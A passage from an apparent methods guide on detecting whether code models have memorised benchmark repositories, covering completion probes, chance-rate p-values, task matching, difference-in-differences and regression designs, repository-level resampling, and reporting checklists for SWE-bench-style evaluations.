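|---|---|---|
| Stars | Users who bookmarked the project | A bookmark does not add another copy of the code |
| Forks | Copies under other GitHub accounts | Builders of training sets delete identical copies |
| Downloads | Installations of the package | Automated systems account for many of them |
| Direct probe | What one model can complete or locate without seeing the project | The model may guess correctly, or refuse to answer |

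A probe can test a model's memory of a project's code, by asking it to complete a snippet, or its memory of the project's layout, by asking which file contains a bug. The two results can disagree, as they did for o3-mini in Liang and colleagues' experiments. When a model faces a bug it has never seen, knowing the layout probably helps most, so it makes sense to run both kinds of probe. The bugs in a file-naming probe should not come from the benchmark, because the model might remember those tasks.

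### BenchChecker's repository test

Wu and colleagues designed a code-completion probe that needs only a model's text output, so it also works on closed models. Most code is useless for this purpose. Any competent model can finish a standard check for a missing value, whether or not it has seen the project. The test therefore uses snippets that meet three conditions:

- **Repeated within the repository.** Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so the test looks for copied blocks of code, recurring text such as licence notices and import lines, and words that often occur together.
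- **Rare elsewhere.** The missing part is a single word that occurs in few other repositories in a large collection of public code.
- **Hard to guess from the context.** A small language model, which has memorised relatively little, must find the word surprising after reading the text before it.

The model receives the snippet up to the missing word and generates many continuations. If any contains the exact word, the query counts as a hit. With so many attempts, a model will get some hits on projects it has never seen, so the test needs a chance rate, *P*<sub>0</sub>. Wu and colleagues found that about 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more regular. For closed models, they estimated the rate from repositories created after the model's training cutoff.

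If the model gets *k* hits in *n* queries, the p-value is the probability of at least that many hits by chance:

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *P*<sub>0</sub><sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* queries out of *n*.

Suppose a model gets ten hits in 50 queries about a Python project. At a chance rate of 0.08, we would expect four hits, and the probability of ten or more is about 0.006. This is good evidence that the model trained on the project's code. For a Java project with a chance rate of 0.2, we would expect ten hits, and the probability of ten or more is about 0.56.

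The formula assumes that the queries are independent, but snippets from one project often resemble each other. If the 50 queries were 25 pairs of near-duplicates, they would count as only five hits in 25, and the p-value would rise to about 0.045. Wu and colleagues therefore remove near-duplicates. Their full version also gives more weight to hits on words that are rarer and harder to guess.

With StarCoder on the repositories of SWE-bench Verified, the full test detected all the repositories in the training data and flagged none of the unseen ones. Dropping any one condition made it less accurate. Without the repetition requirement, it detected only 43% of the repositories in the training data. Without the rarity requirement, it wrongly flagged 49% of the unseen repositories, and without the requirement that the missing words be hard to guess, it wrongly flagged 32%.

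### How accurate the test is

Wu and colleagues measured the test's accuracy on three open models with known training data: StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2. For each language, they added 100 repositories created after the training data's September 2023 cutoff as examples of unseen code. For all three models, the test detected every Verified repository that was in the training data and wrongly flagged at most one of the 100 unseen repositories. It did less well on GrowingBugs, a collection of Java bugs from 171 repositories, where it detected 79% to 83% of the repositories in the training data and wrongly flagged 12% to 24% of the others.

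The near-perfect result for Verified is less impressive than it looks, because the seen repositories are old and famous while the unseen ones are new. Sorting the projects by creation date alone would have separated them perfectly. A harder check would compare projects of the same age, some of which the builders of the training set had left out.

However, creation dates are not a reliable substitute for the test, because new repositories can contain older code. About 90% of the test's false alarms came from such repositories. The new RepoBench projects had the same problem. Wu and colleagues estimated that roughly 15% of them showed strong signs of memorisation, without subtracting the results expected by chance. One flagged project collects Java teaching material, and a project with the same name and similar content has been on GitHub since 2018. Evaluators who need unfamiliar repositories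 should therefore test new ones too.

About half the RepoBench projects had a p-value of 1, which means the model got no hits. With 50 queries and a chance rate of 0.08, this would happen less than 2% of the time, so many of these projects presumably yielded few usable queries, or 0.08 was too high a chance rate for them. A high p-value may therefore mean only that the test had too little power.

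The p-value is also a poor measure of how well a model knows a project, because it depends on the number of queries. Ten hits in 50 and 40 hits in 200 give the same hit rate, but the p-value is about 0.006 for the smaller sample and less than one in a million for the larger. Every closed model in the study passed the 0.05 threshold on all twelve SWE-bench repositories, so a pass can't show whether a model knows Django better than Pylint. The hit rate minus the chance rate is more useful for comparing repositories.

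### Excluding repositories a model knows

Some benchmark builders use a probe to decide which repositories to leave out. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DEVOPS-GYM*, did this for a benchmark in which agents build, monitor and repair software written in Java and Go. They sampled 20 snippets from each candidate repository's build, configuration and test files. The model saw 50 tokens of each snippet and had to write the next 50. A snippet counted as high-risk if the continuation met any of these conditions:

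- Its similarity to the real text, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, was above 0.7.
- It had more than 30 correct tokens before the first mistake (two of the five measures record this in slightly different ways).
- It shared an unbroken stretch of more than 30 tokens with the real text.
- Its BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences, was above 0.5.

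Tang and colleagues' rule excludes a repository if at least 20% of its snippets are high-risk. They did not set the limit lower because about 10% of snippets were high-risk even in the least familiar projects, which they attribute to standard configurations and common coding patterns.

They published rates for 19 repositories and two models, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. These are some of them:

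| Repository | What it is | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beego | Go framework for web applications | 0% | 56% |
| Gin | Go framework for web applications | 13% | 40% |
| Fastjson2 | Java library for the JSON data format | 40% | 73% |
| Hugo | Website generator written in Go | 0% | 13% |
| JUnit | Java testing framework | 10% | 10% |

A popularity count could not have predicted the Beego result, because Beego's popularity is the same for every model tested. JUnit is among the most widely used Java tools, yet it has the lowest rate for Sonnet 4. Across all 19 repositories, the average rate was 12% for GPT-4o and 29% for Sonnet 4.

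Because the two models' rates differ, it is important to specify which rates are used to filter repositories. Of the 19 repositories, 15 would stay in the benchmark with GPT-4o's rates, 11 with the average of the two models, and only four with Sonnet 4's rates. Twenty snippets are also too few for a sharp cut-off. A repository with a true rate of 10% would fail the test about 13% of the time, while one with a true rate of 30% would pass about 11% of the time.

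Excluding familiar repositories makes sense for a benchmark meant to imitate private code. But measuring how much familiarity helps requires comparing results on familiar and unfamiliar repositories.

### What popularity predicts

The clearest positive result comes from programming contests, not repositories. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) compared GPT-4's pass rate on problems from the contest site Codeforces with each problem's GitHub presence, a measure of how often the problem appears in public code. For problems published before the model's training cutoff, the odds ratio was 1.044, so each step up the scale went with 4.4% higher odds of passing. From a pass rate of 50%, that is an increase of about one percentage point. For newer problems the ratio was 0.998, or practically no relationship.

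If popular problems were simply easier, GPT-4 should have done better on them both before and after the cutoff, but it did so only before. The contrast between older and newer problems was weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ratios of 1.025 before the cutoff and 1.014 after it. The measure records how often a single problem appears online, so the results are stronger evidence that models remember individual tasks than that they remember projects.

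Star counts have predicted very little of the difference in pass rates between repositories. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 60 bugs from 13 open-source distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. The rank correlation between pass rate and stars was +0.014, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the date of the fix was −0.109, so models did slightly worse on newer bugs. The paper reports no strong evidence of memorisation. But with only 13 star counts, one per system, the margin of error on the correlation with stars is roughly 0.55 either way.

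*The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) used stars to check whether a performance gain came from memorisation. Models were given an issue from SWE-bench Verified and 12 snippets of the project's code, and could not search for more. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 39.2% of the tasks when each snippet came from a different file, and 46.8% when several could come from the same file. The additional code from one file might have prompted models to recall the fix. If so, the gain should be larger in popular repositories, which models have probably memorised better.

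The correlation between a repository's stars and its gain was only about +0.12. Astropy, with about 4,000 stars, gained 9 points, and scikit-learn, with about 60,000, gained 10. These gains measure the effect of choosing snippets differently, so the correlation doesn't show whether models resolve more tasks in popular repositories. With twelve repositories, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.65. Adkins and Trapaidze point out that all twelve are popular Python projects, so the comparison can't rule out memorisation that affects them all.

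We should expect stars to correlate only weakly with success even if familiarity matters. Suppose stars correlate with familiarity at 0.3, familiarity correlates with success at 0.3, and stars have no other connection with success. The correlation between stars and success would then be only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a study would need nearly a thousand repositories to detect it reliably. Stars are useful for listing well-known projects, but adjusting for them does not remove most differences in familiarity.

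### Choosing comparable tasks

Once the probes are done, the evaluator needs tasks of similar difficulty from repositories that the model knows well and from others that it does not. One way is to match them. For each task from a benchmark repository, the evaluator looks for an outside task that is similar in the features most likely to affect difficulty:

- the size of the repository
- the number of files and separate places that the fix changes
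- the date of the issue
- the programming language
- whether the issue names the faulty file

A suitable match for a Matplotlib bug with a one-file fix might be another Python bug with a one-file fix, reported within six months of the first, in a project between half and twice Matplotlib's size (about 320,000 to 1.3 million lines). The evaluator excludes tasks without a match, so the result applies only to the kinds of task that both groups contain. The evaluator should set the matching limits before seeing any scores, since it is easy to justify loosening them after a disappointing result.

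Matching tasks on difficulty by pairing those that other models solve equally often can hide the effect, because those models were probably trained on Django's code too. A Django bug that they solve half the time may be harder for someone new to both projects than a bug in an obscure project that they also solve half the time.

Evaluators learn different things from matching repositories on popularity and matching them on familiarity. If a model still does better on SWE-bench's repositories than on equally popular ones, popularity doesn't explain the advantage, but familiarity could. If the advantage disappears among repositories that are equally familiar to the model, familiarity probably explains it. An evaluator who matches on familiarity from the start removes the effect they want to measure.

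The evaluator needs fresh tasks from both groups of repositories, because matching by date alone does not show whether the model has seen the tasks. One source is *SWE-rebench* (2025), which runs every model itself with the same simple agent, the same prompts and, where the model allows it, a 128,000-token context. This makes models easier to compare, but it may underrate a model that works best with its own company's agent.

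Prathifkumar and colleagues compared fresh SWE-rebench tasks with the old tasks in Verified, so the two sets differed in both repository and date. A better design would run one pipeline on SWE-bench's repositories and outside ones over the same months, as SWE-bench-Live's split by repository did. When an evaluation includes several models, the tasks have to be newer than the latest of their training cutoffs.

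### Comparing differences

With old and fresh tasks from both groups, an evaluator can make the same kind of calculation as in the renaming experiments, known as difference-in-differences. These numbers are invented:

| Resolve rate | Old tasks | Fresh tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark repositories | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Outside repositories | 52% | 44% | 8 |

If *B* is the resolve rate on benchmark repositories and *O* the rate on outside ones, the estimate is

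(*B*<sub>old</sub> − *B*<sub>fresh</sub>) − (*O*<sub>old</sub> − *O*<sub>fresh</sub>) = (70 − 50) − (52 − 44) = 12 points.

The 8-point drop on outside repositories estimates the effect of age alone, which could arise, for example, because recent bugs are harder. The other 12 points are an advantage that only the old benchmark tasks have, and memorisation is the most likely cause.

Repository-level memory mostly cancels out of this calculation, because knowing Django helps with its old and new bugs alike. It would appear in the 6-point gap that remains between the two groups on fresh tasks, mixed with any difference in difficulty. To separate it from difficulty, the evaluator can compare two models that know the repositories to different degrees. Suppose that model C knows repository 1 much better than model D does, and that they know repository 2 equally well:

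| Resolve rate on fresh tasks | Model C | Model D | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Repository 2 | 50% | 44% | 6 |

Both models attempt the same tasks, so a hard repository lowers both scores. Model C's 6-point lead on repository 2 is an estimate of how much better it is in general. The remaining 15 − 6 = 9 points of its lead on repository 1 are an estimate of the benefit of knowing that repository. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could have served as C and D, with Beego as repository 1 and the Go search tool fzf as repository 2. Sonnet 4 had a far higher rate of high-risk snippets than GPT-4o on Beego, but on fzf the rates were 13% for Sonnet 4 and 19% for GPT-4o.

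The method assumes that model C's general advantage is the same in both repositories. This would be wrong if, for instance, C were especially good at web applications and only one of the repositories were a web application. Repeating the comparison across many pairs of repositories makes it less likely that such a strength explains the overall result.

Estimates of this kind need many tasks. When the four scores come from separate sets of *n* tasks each and are near 50%, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*n*. With 300 tasks in each set, that is 11 points, so an estimate of 12 points would barely be statistically significant. A margin of 5 points would require more than 1,500 tasks in each set.

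Comparing results on the same tasks reduces the margin of error considerably. Adkins and Trapaidze gave Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B either 4 or 40 snippets for each of 499 tasks. Allowing several snippets per file raised the model's resolve rate by 4.8 points with 4 snippets and by 9.2 points with 40. The difference between the two gains was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 6.2. A comparison of old and fresh tasks can't use the same tasks for both, so comparing models C and D is more practical for a small team.

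### A regression for many models and repositories

A regression combines all these comparisons and adjusts for differences that matching has left. Let π be the probability that model *m* resolves task *t* from repository *r*. A suitable logistic regression is

log(π / (1 − π)) = *a*<sub>*m*</sub> + *b* *F*<sub>*mr*</sub> + *c* *S*<sub>*mt*</sub> + *d* *F*<sub>*mr*</sub> *S*<sub>*mt*</sub> + *e* *D*<sub>*t*</sub> + *u*<sub>*r*</sub>.

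The terms are:

- *a*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's general skill.
- *F*<sub>*mr*</sub> is the model's familiarity with the repository, such as its hit rate above chance.
- *S*<sub>*mt*</sub> is 1 if the task is older than the model's training cutoff and 0 if it is fresh.
- *D*<sub>*t*</sub> is the task's difficulty, for example the number of files in the fix.
- *u*<sub>*r*</sub> is an effect for each repository, which covers anything that makes its tasks easier or harder for every model.

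The coefficient *b* measures how much familiarity helps on fresh tasks, whose solutions the model cannot have seen, so it estimates the benefit of repository-level memory. The coefficient *d* measures how much more familiarity helps on old tasks. A positive *d* would suggest that models also remember individual solutions from the projects they know best.

Fitting this regression with a separate effect for every repository requires results from several models. With only one model, each repository has one familiarity score and one effect of its own, so any advantage on Django could come from either. The models must also differ in which repositories they are most familiar with. If Django is the most familiar repository and Pylint the least familiar for every model, by similar margins, adding models won't help.

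The same coefficient can mean very different changes in the percentage of tasks resolved, depending on where a model starts. Suppose a 10-point rise in the hit rate adds 0.3 to the log-odds of resolving a task. A model that resolves 50% of tasks would rise to about 57%, but one at 90% would rise only to about 92%. On a benchmark that models have nearly solved, a familiarity effect may be too small to see in the scores even if it is substantial on harder tasks.

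Yan and colleagues used a regression of this type to measure how much logs and other debugging information help an agent. Ten models attempted the 31 hardest bugs with and without the information, which gave 620 results. The regression included a separate effect for each model and each bug. It estimated a gain of 18.9 points, almost the same as the 19.0-point difference in the raw scores.

On the log-odds scale, the variance between bugs (4.62) was about five times the variance between models (0.93). Such large differences in difficulty could easily hide a familiarity effect. When all the models attempt the same tasks, including an effect for each task therefore controls for difficulty better than a list of difficulty measures, because it also covers sources of difficulty that nobody measured.

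Errors in the familiarity score usually make its effect look smaller. If half the variation in the scores were noise from using too few snippets, a simple regression would find only about half the true effect. Refusals, like those of Claude Opus 5 in Cuadron and Gupta's probe, also introduce errors, because a model that declines to continue a snippet appears unfamiliar with the code even if it has memorised it.

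### Resampling by repository

Because tasks from one project resemble each other, a calculation that treats them as independent usually gives too narrow an interval. One remedy is to resample whole repositories:

1. Draw twelve repositories at random from the twelve in the benchmark, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the tasks from each one, twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Recalculate the result.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

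In Adkins and Trapaidze's comparison of snippets, GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 7.6 points has an interval of about 3.6 to 11.6 if the tasks are treated as independent. When they resampled by repository, the interval widened to between 0.8 and 13.1. With a simpler snippet search, the gain was 5.7 points and appeared statistically significant, but the resampled interval ran from −0.9 to 8.6, which includes zero.

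The researchers acknowledge that twelve repositories are few for this method. For Qwen3.6-27B, resampling gave an interval of 0.9 to 4.9 points, narrower than the interval of about 0.9 to 6.3 for independent tasks. When the researchers left out one repository at a time, GPT-5.6 Sol's gain stayed between 6.1 and 9.2 points, so no single repository was responsible for it.

### How many repositories a benchmark is worth

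Uneven shares make the problem worse. If *w*<sub>*r*</sub> is repository *r*'s share of the tasks, the effective number of repositories is

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = 1 / Σ *w*<sub>*r*</sub>².

Twelve equal shares would give 12. The task counts that Yu and colleagues list for Verified are 231, 75, 44, 34, 32, 22, 22, 19, 10, 8, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 64,600, so

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = 500² / 64,600 ≈ 3.9.

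Verified's tasks are spread unevenly across twelve repositories, so the choice of projects affects its average score about as much as it would with only four equally represented repositories. If resolve rates vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier calculation for SWE-bench Pro, the average would have a 95% margin of about 8 points either way with twelve equal shares and about 15 points with Verified's actual shares. Adding more Django tasks would widen the margin.

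Dropping Django would remove nearly half the tasks but raise the effective number of repositories to 6.4. Another option is to keep Django but use at most 30 tasks from any repository, which would leave 234 tasks and an effective number of 9.1. The smaller sample would add some random error, but the score would depend much less on how well a model knows one project.

The outside group has the same problem. Even if the seven outside repositories used by Liang and colleagues supplied equal numbers of tasks, the choice of projects on both sides would give the gap a margin of

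1.96 × 15 × √(1/3.9 + 1/7) ≈ 19 points,

again assuming a standard deviation of 15. More outside repositories would help, but Verified's small effective number sets a limit. Even with hundreds of them, the margin would stay near 15 points unless the evaluator also reduced Django's share.

### What to report

A reader can judge whether familiarity explains a difference in scores if the evaluator publishes:

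- each model's version and training cutoff, and the date of the test
- the agent program, its limits on turns and cost, and whether it could reach the web or the project's later history
- each model's familiarity with each repository, with the number of snippets, the chance rate and any refusals
- the number of tasks and the resolve rate for each repository, with old and fresh tasks separate
- the size of the repositories and fixes in each group, and the share of issues that name the faulty file
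- the rules for matching or excluding tasks, and whether the evaluator set them before seeing the scores
- the effective number of repositories, an interval from resampling by repository, and the result without the largest repository
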